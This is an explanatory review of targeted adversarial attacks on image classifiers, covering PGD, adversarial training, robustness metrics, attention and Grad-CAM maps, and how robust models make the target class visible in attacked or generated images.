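# Adversarial attacks that make a target concept visible in an image, and what attention maps show about them

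## Background: targeted attacks, robust training and attention maps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In computer vision, the input is usually a photograph, the model is a neural network that labels photographs, and the alteration is a small change to the pixel values, called the perturbation. The perturbation can be too faint for a person to notice. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. For example, an attack on a photograph of a dog might succeed only if the model labels it "airliner".

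The perturbation from an attack on an ordinary model usually looks like noise, even when amplified. Attacks on some models, mostly ones trained to resist them, can produce a picture of the target. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a wallet to make the model label it "beaver", and a beaver's head appeared in the image.

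### The targeted attack

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. A classifier takes these numbers and returns a probability for every label it knows. The attacker needs a single number for how far the model is from the chosen answer, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss towards the target label *t*:

$$J(x, t) = -\log p(t \mid x)$$

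This loss is about 4.6 if the model gives "airliner" a probability of 1%, and about 0.01 if the probability is 99%. The attack changes the image *x* to make the loss small.

The gradient tells the attacker how. For each value in the image, it gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, except that in training the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. (Computing the gradient directly requires access to the weights, which is what researchers mean by a "white-box" attack.)

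Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote the targeted update like this:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_n - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, t))\,\}$$

The original image is *x*, the image after *n* steps is *x_n*, the step size is α, and ε is the budget: the most that any value may differ from its original. The minus sign is there because the attacker wants the target's loss to fall. The sign function keeps the direction of the gradient and discards its size, so a value moves by exactly α whether the loss depends on it strongly or barely at all. Then the clip pulls back anything that has gone too far:

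$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'\} = \min\{255,\; x+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\epsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

Most papers call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), the name Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their formula is for the untargeted version, which steps along the gradient of the loss for the correct label and so pushes the image away from that label without specifying a wrong one. They also start from a random point inside the budget instead of the clean image.

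Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and the attack uses steps of 2 and a budget of 8, the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes. If the target's loss keeps falling as the value rises, four steps take it to 128. The fifth step would make it 130, but the clip returns it to 128, where it stays however many more steps the attack takes, unless the gradient changes sign. The value can then come back down, but never below 112.

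Running the attack for longer can't push the perturbation past the budget, but it can make the perturbation much more effective. The attacker recomputes the gradient on the current image at every step, and the best direction for changing one pixel value depends on the current values of the others. Pixel values can therefore keep switching between the upper and lower limits of the budget long after most of them have first reached a limit.

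A budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each value in an image by only about 3% of the brightness range. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and the attack can change all of them by the full amount at once. Shifts in scattered directions produce a slight grain, while thousands of neighbouring values shifting together can form a faint shape. Which of the two appears depends on the gradient.

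This cap on the largest change to any single value is called an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget. Some experiments instead use an ℓ2 budget, which caps the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). An ℓ2 budget allows a few values to change a lot if the rest hardly change.

What a visible target means depends heavily on the size of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues kept their later experiments to 16/255 or less, because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they see them at all. Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget above half the brightness range lets an attacker turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, which defeats every possible classifier. Researchers also generate pictures by running the same kind of optimisation with a very large budget or no limit, following the gradient towards a chosen label for as long as they like. Srinivas,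 Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, list this rudimentary image synthesis among the known abilities of robust models. If a recognisable dog emerges when there is no limit, it is evidence about what the model associates with "dog". The same result is more surprising at 8/255, because the optimisation could change each pixel only slightly and had to build on whatever was already in the photograph.

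### Adversarial training

The most common way to make a model resist these attacks is to attack it while it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum. For a training set of *N* images it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximization is an attack. For each image *x_i* with correct label *y_i*, it looks for the perturbation *δ_i* that makes the loss *L* as large as possible for the model's current weights θ, without changing any value by more than the budget ε. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. It adjusts the weights to keep the average loss over the *N* images low, even under the worst perturbations.

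The trainer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each against the current network, and then updates the weights on the attacked versions with their correct labels. Each update changes the network slightly, so the attacks on the next batch are different. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per image. Each step needs its own gradient calculation, so this method takes several times more computation than normal training.

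If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the loss close to zero, no attack within the budget would work on those images. PGD doesn't solve it exactly, because it can stop at a perturbation that has a higher loss than those near it but not the highest within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would rarely find a perturbation with a much higher loss, though Mądry and colleagues present that only as a conjecture.

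When the same group approximated the inner problem with a one-step attack at a large budget, the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and predicted the same class for every image. Even when adversarial training succeeded, it reduced accuracy on clean images. A wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

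### What a robustness figure means

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. Interpreting either number requires knowing the attack and its perturbation budget.

Measured robust accuracy depends on how hard the attacker works and how much access the attacker has to the model. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy is 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Against perturbations built on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, it is 86.0%. All four of these figures are "robust accuracy at 8/255". The lowest is the one to take seriously, but even that is only an upper limit,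 since a better attack could reduce it further.

In a targeted attack, accuracy and attack success rate don't add up to 100%, because the model can choose a wrong class other than the target. Zoran and colleagues report both measures for an adversarially trained ResNet-152 (a standard deep image classifier) on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attack has a perturbation budget of 16/255 and random target classes. The last column is the remainder, the share of images assigned to other wrong classes.

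| Attack steps | Correct label | Attacker's label | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.5% | 7.6% | 38.9% |
| 100 | 36.9% | 43.5% | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 29.5% | 55.8% | 14.7% |

The attack does not account for all of that last column, since this model mislabels about 29% of clean photographs. After ten steps the attack has lowered accuracy considerably but has almost never made the model predict the target, so there is little reason to expect the target to be visible in most of those images.

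Whether an attack has a target also affects measured accuracy. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the most robust model that Zoran and colleagues built kept about 47% accuracy against 250 steps of targeted PGD, but 9.8% against 200 steps of untargeted PGD. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the model mistake one dog breed for a similar one, which is easy to do.

Short attacks can make a weak defence look good. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a training method that pushes a network to give a clean image and its attacked version similar class scores. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their listed attack takes ten steps of 2/255, and a pixel value needs eight of those steps to reach the edge of the budget. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding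 the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD on the released models for up to 1,000 steps at the same budget. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack reached its target on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from different, unreleased models, so the comparison is imperfect. But the released models had a bumpier loss surface, which slowed gradient descent without stopping it.

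Gradient masking occurs when a defence appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker. One check is to attack without gradients, by making small random changes to the image and observing how the output changes. If this works better than PGD, it suggests masking. Zoran and colleagues ran this test on their own model and the gradient-free attack did worse than PGD, which is evidence against masking. Masking also affects whether an attack can make the target visible, because the attacker uses the gradient to decide how to change the image, and a masked gradient is a poor guide.

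A common remedy is to fix the test in advance. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune, two of them variants of PGD. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Using this test, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust vision, report an adversarially trained ImageNet model with 75.05% accuracy on clean images and 47.42% under attack at 4/255. The second figure is not comparable to the 45.8% on CIFAR-10 above, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many labels and the test used half the budget and a stronger set of attacks.

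### Attention weights and Grad-CAM

Attention is a component inside many networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it in terms of queries, keys and values, all of which are lists of numbers that the network computes. In an image model, each location (a cell in a coarse grid laid over the picture) has a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The query represents what the current step of the computation needs. The network multiplies the query with each key to get a score per location, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

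$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With three locations and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A location's weight shrinks when another location's score rises, even if its own score stays the same, so an attack could reduce the weight on one location by raising the score of another.

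The attention weights form an attention map when laid over the image. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) made such maps for a captioning system that computes a new set of weights for each word. The image classifier of Zoran and colleagues uses a 28 by 28 grid and issues four queries at each of up to sixteen steps, so a single photograph can yield up to 64 maps. A single published attention map from such a model is therefore either one of these maps or a combination of several.

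Grad-CAM works on networks that have no attention component at all. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers consist of many channels, each a small grid that records where some learned feature occurs. The user chooses a class *c* and a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and computes:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

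The first formula takes the gradient of the class score *y^c* (before it becomes a probability) with respect to every cell of channel *A^k*, and averages it over the channel's *Z* cells. This gives one weight per channel, which roughly measures how much the class score would rise if that feature were stronger. The second formula adds up the channels using these weights and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose one channel responds at 4 on the left of the picture and has weight 0.5, while another responds at 5 on the right and has weight −0.3. The left cell gets 2, and the right cell gets 0 because its total is −1.5. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negatives because those areas probably belong to other classes, and found that the maps located objects less well when they kept them.

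For the networks they used, the result is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches smoothly over the photograph. A faint dog's ear added by an attack could easily fit inside a single cell.

A Grad-CAM map also depends on which class the user asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a dog and a cat until the model gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the two animals. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that the method withstands adversarial noise, but these maps show where the remaining evidence for a dog and a cat lies, not what made the model answer "airliner".

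The literature calls both kinds of picture "attention maps". Zoran and colleagues use the term for softmax weights that their model computes and uses to produce its answer. Mao and colleagues use it for the output of Grad-CAM and similar methods, which run after the model has answered and don't affect the answer. From here on, "attention map" means only the first kind, and "attribution heat map" means the second.

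Two things remain to be explained, and the first is why the target becomes visible. The PGD update moves each value a fixed distance up or down and clips the result, and nothing in this procedure favours recognisable shapes. If a beaver appears, the information about beavers must have come from the model, through the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for gradients that pick out or add features people associate with a class. In 2023 they still described the mechanism behind them as unknown.

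The second question is whether the maps explain any of this. In one attack by Zoran and colleagues with "bloodhound" as the target, some of the model's attention moved from the main object to a clump of branches in the background, which on close inspection had come to look a little like a bloodhound. The map alone can't show whether the attack worked because it drew attention away, since the attention might have moved as a by-product of a change that would have fooled the model anyway.

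## Demonstrations: what appears when an image is optimised towards a label

### The same attack on ordinary and robust models

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) trained ordinary and robust classifiers on the same data and ran the same attack on each. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. Images produced by attacking the ordinary models look like noisy copies of the originals. Those produced by attacking the robust models show features of a different class, often clearly enough that a person could mistake them for examples of that class.

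The budgets were far larger than in a normal attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the ℓ2 budget was 40, compared with 1 in training, and the ℓ∞ budget was a quarter of the brightness range, 50 times the training value. The exception was the ℓ∞ attack on MNIST, which used 0.3 for both training and attack. Some increase is hard to avoid because robust models are designed so that small changes rarely alter their answers. The attacks on ordinary models had the same budgets, which were large enough to change much of the picture, but they still produced grain.

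The attack was untargeted, so nobody chose the new class in advance. The experiment shows that moving an image away from one class, on a robust model, tends to add features of another, which isn't quite the same as adding features of a chosen class. Tsipras and colleagues mention an earlier targeted result by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised a network's input gradients during training and found that images of digits and characters altered by targeted attacks came to resemble the target class.

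Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradients, after only scaling them and clipping extreme values. On robust models the gradients follow edges and other parts of the object that matter to a viewer, while on ordinary models they look like static. They took the robust models' gradients as some evidence against gradient masking, because following them eventually produces pictures of other classes. They described the experiments as exploratory.

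### Generating pictures with a classifier

A year later, much the same group used the effect as a tool for image synthesis in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). They ran targeted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found that the resulting images resembled whichever class they targeted. For this demonstration, on Restricted ImageNet, they took 500 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 300. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1, can be at most 388 apart, so a budget of 300 barely limits the attack.

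The attack with an ℓ2 budget differs slightly from the ℓ∞ version described earlier. In its usual form, the attacker scales the gradient *g* to a fixed length instead of keeping only its signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it has grown too long:

$$\delta_{n+1} = P_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_n - \alpha\,\frac{g_n}{\|g_n\|_2}\right), \qquad P_\epsilon(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right\}$$

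Pixel values that matter a lot to the target now move further than values that barely matter.

To generate a new picture, Santurkar and colleagues needed somewhere to start. They shrank the training images of the desired class by a factor of four, computed the mean and covariance of the pixel values, drew a random sample from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and enlarged it again. From this seed *x*₀ they solved

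$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

with PGD. For ImageNet, the budget was 40 and the attack took 60 steps of size 1. A different seed gives a different picture, which is the only source of variety, because the optimisation itself involves no chance.

The seed already has colours typical of the class, roughly where they usually occur, so some of the resemblance exists before the first gradient step. It has no fine detail, though, so the eyes and fur in a finished dog have to come from the classifier. The ImageNet classifier was correct on only 45% of photographs. Evidently a model can be mediocre at telling 1,000 categories apart and still have gradients that produce recognisable images of them.

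On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored better than those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on one standard measure of image quality and much worse on another. The first measure, the Inception Score, is higher when a separate classifier called Inception assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. The robust classifier's images scored 259.0, BigGAN's 233.1 and real training images 331.9. The second, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of Inception's internal features on generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier's images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's Inception Score was lower than BigGAN's, at 7.5 against 9.22.

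Santurkar and colleagues sensibly explain that their images are adversarial examples, which often fool models other than the one they were made for. A score based on another classifier's confidence is therefore unsuitable for them. The score of 259.0 shows that a second network also assigns the target label to these images, which it could do even if no person saw the target in them.

The same classifier handled several other tasks with small changes to the objective:

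- **Inpainting.** They replaced a random 60-by-60 patch with the image's average colour and optimised towards the true class, with a penalty for changing anything outside the patch. The attack took 720 steps of 0.1 within a budget of 21 (the published table has the step count and step size in each other's columns). Many fillings looked close to the original. Some showed something different but plausible, and some were plainly wrong.
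- **Translation between classes.** They trained a classifier only to separate horses from zebras, apples from oranges, or summer from winter landscapes, and then pushed photographs from one side to the other. The attack mostly altered colour, texture and stripes.
- **Super-resolution.** They enlarged small images and sharpened them by raising the score of the true class. On Restricted ImageNet this gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for ordinary bicubic enlargement, which is a small gain.
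- **Sketches.** Starting from animal drawings by a graduate student with no art training, PGD towards a chosen class produced something closer to a photograph.

When Santurkar and colleagues trained the horse-and-zebra classifier with an ℓ∞ budget, the translation from zebra to horse stopped making sense. The model appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. That association would help the classifier if blue sky separated the two sets of photographs, but adding blue sky does not make a zebra look like a horse. The attack can add only what the classifier uses, and even a robust classifier may use the background. The group attributed the failure to the simplicity of the task and expected richer data sets to help.

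### Single features and whole scenes

The same optimisation also works on finer targets than a class label, such as parts of a network that have no name. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied it to the layer just before the output. This layer's activations form a list of numbers, *R(x)*, from which the final layer computes the class scores. The researchers picked one number in the list and changed the image to make it as large as possible.

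When an image is optimised to raise a chosen activation in an ordinary network, the activation rises, but the image looks meaningless or much like the starting image. In a robust network, raising a given activation tended to produce the same recognisable pattern from every starting image tested, including pure noise. Test-set photographs that produced a high value of the same activation also contained the pattern, so it isn't just an artefact of the optimisation. Researchers had previously obtained clearer pictures from ordinary networks by adding constraints such as random shifts and rotations, but these make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the constraints.

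Engstrom and colleagues used this to edit photographs. They chose an activation that seemed to correspond to stripes, started from a random image, and stopped as soon as that activation exceeded all the others in the layer. Stopping early added stripes while keeping the original content. The researchers chose the names "stripes" and "red limbs" to describe what they saw, and no label in the training data corresponds to either.

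The effect extends to segmentation networks, which assign each pixel to a class such as person, car or background. In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) adversarially trained two such networks. He blanked out a 100-by-100 pixel region in each of seven photographs and optimised the region so that the network's output matched the correct map of classes. Optimising against an ordinary network produced fine, repetitive patterns, while the robust networks mostly yielded plausible colours and shapes. In a picture of an airliner, a rudder appeared with one robust network and what seem to be cabin windows with another.

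Given only a class map and a flat image of average colour, one robust network produced a mass of car-like shapes where the cars belonged and parts of human limbs where the person belonged. These results were less realistic than those Santurkar and colleagues got from classifiers, which surprised Sandoval-Segura because a segmentation network learns from far more detailed labels. Limited training may explain the difference, since he had the resources for only nine passes through the training data for one network and three for the other. The better of the two still labelled 80.4% of pixels correctly under attack, compared with 20.5% for the ordinary network, but it did poorly on clean images when each class counted equally. He also tried a network that combined an adversarially trained feature extractor with ordinary training for the segmentation task. It resisted attacks fairly well but filled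 the holes only slightly better than the ordinary network.

### Budget, norm, steps and starting image

An ℓ2 budget is hard to picture. One way is to ask how far every value in a 224-by-224 image could move if the attack spread the budget evenly:

| ℓ2 budget | Even change per value (out of 255) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Adversarial training on ImageNet by Santurkar and colleagues |
| 12 | 8 | The most an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can use |
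| 40 | 26 | Their generation of ImageNet pictures |
| 60 | 39 | Their translation between ImageNet classes |
| 300 | 197 | Their first targeted demonstration |

The pictures in this literature were therefore made with perturbation budgets well above those usually associated with adversarial attacks. Even for the generated ImageNet images, the perturbation could be more than three times as long as in an 8/255 attack.

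Engstrom and colleagues come closest to following one image through growing budgets. They changed a source image to make its activations *R(x)* match those of a target image, with a budget limiting how far the source could move. On an ordinary network, a small budget was enough for a close match, and the source still looked like itself. On a robust network, the match stayed poor until the budget was far larger than the one used in training. Even at small budgets, though, the image showed some salient features of the target, and without a limit it came to resemble the target in its main features. The target is another photograph's activations, so this isn't direct evidence about labels. But it suggests a gradual change, with traces of the target appearing well before the activations match closely.

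Tsipras and colleagues showed a similar-looking smooth series from an original image to its attacked version. They made it by blending the two end images in varying proportions, so the intermediate pictures aren't what the attack would produce at intermediate budgets.

The choice of norm determines how concentrated the change can be. An ℓ2 budget of 40 is enough to shift every value in a 46-by-46 patch by half the brightness range if the rest of the image stays the same. An ℓ∞ budget of 26/255 allows a perturbation of the same total length, but only if it is spread over the entire picture. The ℓ2 attack therefore seems better suited to painting a new object in one place. Tsipras and colleagues also got recognisable results with ℓ∞ attacks, though they needed a budget of 64/255 on Restricted ImageNet.

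Sometimes the number of steps limits how far an image can change before the budget does. Santurkar and colleagues gave their horse-and-zebra attack a budget of 60 but ran it for 80 steps of 0.5. If each step has a fixed length, as in the update above, the image can move at most 40 from its starting point, so it never reaches the budget. Anyone comparing two published pictures needs to know both the budget and the number of steps.

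The optimised image keeps more of the starting image than one might expect. Sketches keep their outlines and poses. Santurkar and colleagues traced the blocky look of their super-resolution images to the crude enlargement they had started from, which the optimisation never fully removed. This is useful for editing a photograph, but it makes it harder to find out what a model associates with a class, since a recognisable result may owe part of its shape to the starting image. A flat or random starting image is a harder test because it doesn't supply a recognisable shape.

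### Later uses: steering image generators

By 2022 diffusion models had overtaken the generators of BigGAN's kind, and nobody serious was going to compete with them by running PGD on a classifier. Researchers combined the two instead. A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. In classifier guidance, the generator also computes the gradient

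$$s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t, t)$$

at each step *t* and nudges the half-finished image *x_t* along it. Here *y* is the class the user wants and *s* sets the strength of the nudge. This is a targeted attack in all but name, with a denoising step between one push and the next. If the classifier is an ordinary one, the pushes may contain much the same noise that an attack on it would.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the ordinary classifier used to guide diffusion with an adversarially trained one. They couldn't use an existing robust classifier because the guiding classifier has to work on images at every noise level. They trained a new one on noisy ImageNet images at 128 by 128 pixels, attacking each image with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and stopping as soon as the attack succeeded. As a check, they ran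 a plain targeted attack on both classifiers, with seven steps and a budget of 100. Attacking the robust classifier produced images that matched the target better and had less noise.

The robust guide improved the generator modestly. FID fell from 2.97 with the ordinary guide to 2.85 with the robust one, compared with 5.91 with no guide. Precision, the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. FID also depends on the Inception network, so the objection to the Inception Score applies to it too, though less strongly.

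Kawar and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the two guides. For 200 randomly chosen classes, they made one image with each guide from the same random seed and asked which was more realistic and better aligned with the description. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust guide's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary guide's, and the rest rated the two the same. This is a clear but modest preference. The question also combines realism with fit to the label, and the diffusion model was already given the class and could draw it without either guide. The survey shows that robust gradients help a good generator a little, but it doesn't measure how recognisable the target would be if the gradients alone had to produce it.

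Two other projects use the idea differently. *MAGIC* (2022) makes images whose layout follows a mask, using a "quasi-robust" classifier that is adversarially trained on small perturbations so that it stays accurate on clean photographs. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that gradually transforms noise into images. One of its two methods trains a classifier to tell whether a half-finished image lies on a path the model would take to a real photograph or on the path it actually takes when generating. The classifier's gradient then pushes the image towards the path to a real photograph. The method trains the classifier adversarially to keep this gradient stable and meaningful, although the "class" is not something a person would recognise.

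### Later uses: counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers the question of what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. For an image *x\** and a desired class *y′*, the usual objective is

$$\min_x\; r(x^*, x) + \lambda\,\ell(f(x), y')$$

where *r* measures the distance between the images, ℓ is the classification loss and λ sets the balance between them. This is a targeted attack with a penalty on distance in place of a fixed budget. Wachter and colleagues, who set out the objective in 2017, acknowledged the overlap and called adversarial examples "counterfactuals by another name".

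Optimising an image towards a label on an ordinary classifier usually adds noise that produces the target label but explains nothing to a person. On a robust classifier the change can be visible, and several groups have used robust classifiers to produce visual explanations. These images explain only the robust classifier, so they don't help a hospital understand the ordinary model it actually uses.

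Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, try to get around this by explaining the ordinary classifier and using a robust network only to measure distance. Their images come from a StyleGAN generator *g*, which turns a short list of numbers *z* (the latent code) into a picture. Searching over *z* instead of pixels rules out most plain noise. Zaher and colleagues point out that it still allows some adversarial examples, because a capable generator can also make realistic images that fool a classifier without showing the target.

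They begin with two real images, the one to explain and an arbitrary one from the desired class, and join their latent codes with a path of points *z*₀ to *z_T*. The cost of the path is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2$$

Here *h_k* is the activation of layer *k* in the robust network, *w_k* stops large layers from dominating, and *δt* is the spacing between points. A jump in the robust network's features increases *E*, so minimising *E* gives a series of images that changes smoothly in those features. A geodesic is the shortest path under a given measure of distance, hence the title.

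In the first phase, both ends of the path stay fixed and only the points between them move. In the second, the far end can move too, and the method adds the ordinary classifier's loss for the desired class to the objective, with a weight that grows over time. At intervals, the method finds the points on the path that the classifier already assigns to the desired class and makes the one nearest the original image the new end. This gradually moves the end of the path back towards the original for as long as it keeps the new label.

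Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three image data sets. The design suits explanation, but it changes what we can infer from a visible target. The search starts from a real picture of the target class, and a generator trained on real images produces every frame. If the target is clear in the last frame, much of that clarity comes from the real picture and the generator. In the older experiments with PGD on pixels, the picture could come only from the starting image and the classifier.

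### How often the target appears

Most of the evidence so far consists of pictures in papers, which readers have to judge by eye. Santurkar and colleagues show randomly selected examples throughout, which partly answers the concern that they printed only the good ones. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also picked starting images and targets at random, for classifiers that average their predictions over noisy copies of the image. They found that the generated pictures often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. Sandoval-Segura, by contrast, hand-picked the photograph of a car for his test of whether robust networks would restore matching headlights, and the networks did not restore them.

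Although the images were selected at random, neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Santurkar and colleagues report the share of attacked images in which a person could name the class. An attack success rate doesn't measure this, since the solar dish with too many dishes and the horse made of blue sky could both count as successes. The two groups also didn't test how visibility changes as the budget for a targeted attack shrinks from 40 or 300 to the equivalent of 8/255. Someone who has seen only their pictures could easily overestimate how visible the target class would be after an attack of that size.

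## Controlled comparisons: is robustness needed for a visible target, and is it enough?

Adversarial training makes a network more robust, but it also changes the images the network learns from and lowers its accuracy on clean photographs. Comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one doesn't show which of these differences makes the target visible. Later experiments varied the training method, the amount of robustness and the attack.

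### Robustness without adversarial training

Randomised smoothing is a way to make a classifier robust that doesn't require attacking it during training. It takes a network *f* and replaces its answer on an image *x* with its average answer over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+\varepsilon)\,]$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. A perturbation much smaller than the noise barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the average barely changes. This is true of every possible attack, which gives a mathematical guarantee that the prediction stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of the image. No known algorithm can give such a guarantee for a large adversarially trained network. However, nobody can compute the average exactly, so software has to estimate it from a sample.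 A larger σ gives more robustness but less accuracy.

Kaur and colleagues trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 on noisy photographs and then smoothed it with σ = 0.5. They ran targeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 40 on this network, an adversarially trained one and an ordinary one. The resulting images resembled the target for both robust networks but not for the ordinary one, so adversarial training is not essential for making the target visible.

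The value of σ also affected how the target appeared. With σ at 0.25, the attack tended to scatter features of the target around the image, while at 1.0 it tended to produce a single coherent object.

Smoothing makes a classifier robust, but it also reduces noise in the attacker's gradient, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so anyone attacking a smoothed network has to average gradients over noisy copies of the image (Kaur and colleagues used 20 per step), which cancels some of the noise.

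### How little robustness is enough

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 network with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 was as accurate on clean images as the ordinary one, at about 90.9%. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy fell to 34.3% at a budget of 4/255 and to 4.5% at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 kept 47.4% accuracy under the 8/255 attack. Ten steps is a short attack, so stronger ones would probably lower all three accuracies under PGD.

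The first network is not robust by the usual 8/255 standard, but its gradients aligned well with the objects in the photographs. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack at 32/255. The attack added noise to images on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained networks it often produced images resembling another class, turning a cat into a dog or a truck into a car.

The evidence is a handful of pictures, and nobody chose the new classes in advance. Even the weakest network had some robustness, whereas the ordinary one scored 0.01% at 4/255. The experiment therefore shows that little robustness is needed, but not whether a network with none would work. It also suggests that accuracy under a standard attack may be the wrong measure, which fits the proposal by Srinivas and colleagues that what matters is robustness to changes that lead away from realistic images.

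More robustness isn't always better for related uses. Aggarwal and colleagues used attribution heat maps to draw a box around the bird in each photograph, using networks that had never been trained on such boxes. The box overlapped sufficiently with the correct one in 60.4% of photographs for an ordinary ResNet-50 and in 77.9% for the network with the weakest adversarial training. With stronger adversarial training, the figure fell to 74.6% and then 69.9%.

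If a perturbation made on one network transfers to another, producing the target label there too, it must have changed something that both networks use. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training to perturb 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each toward a random target with a budget of 16/255, and then gave the perturbed images to other networks.

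VGG-16, an older convolutional network, assigned the target label to 40.0% of the images when the perturbations came from an ordinary ResNet-50, and to 78.8% when they came from a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, that budget changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

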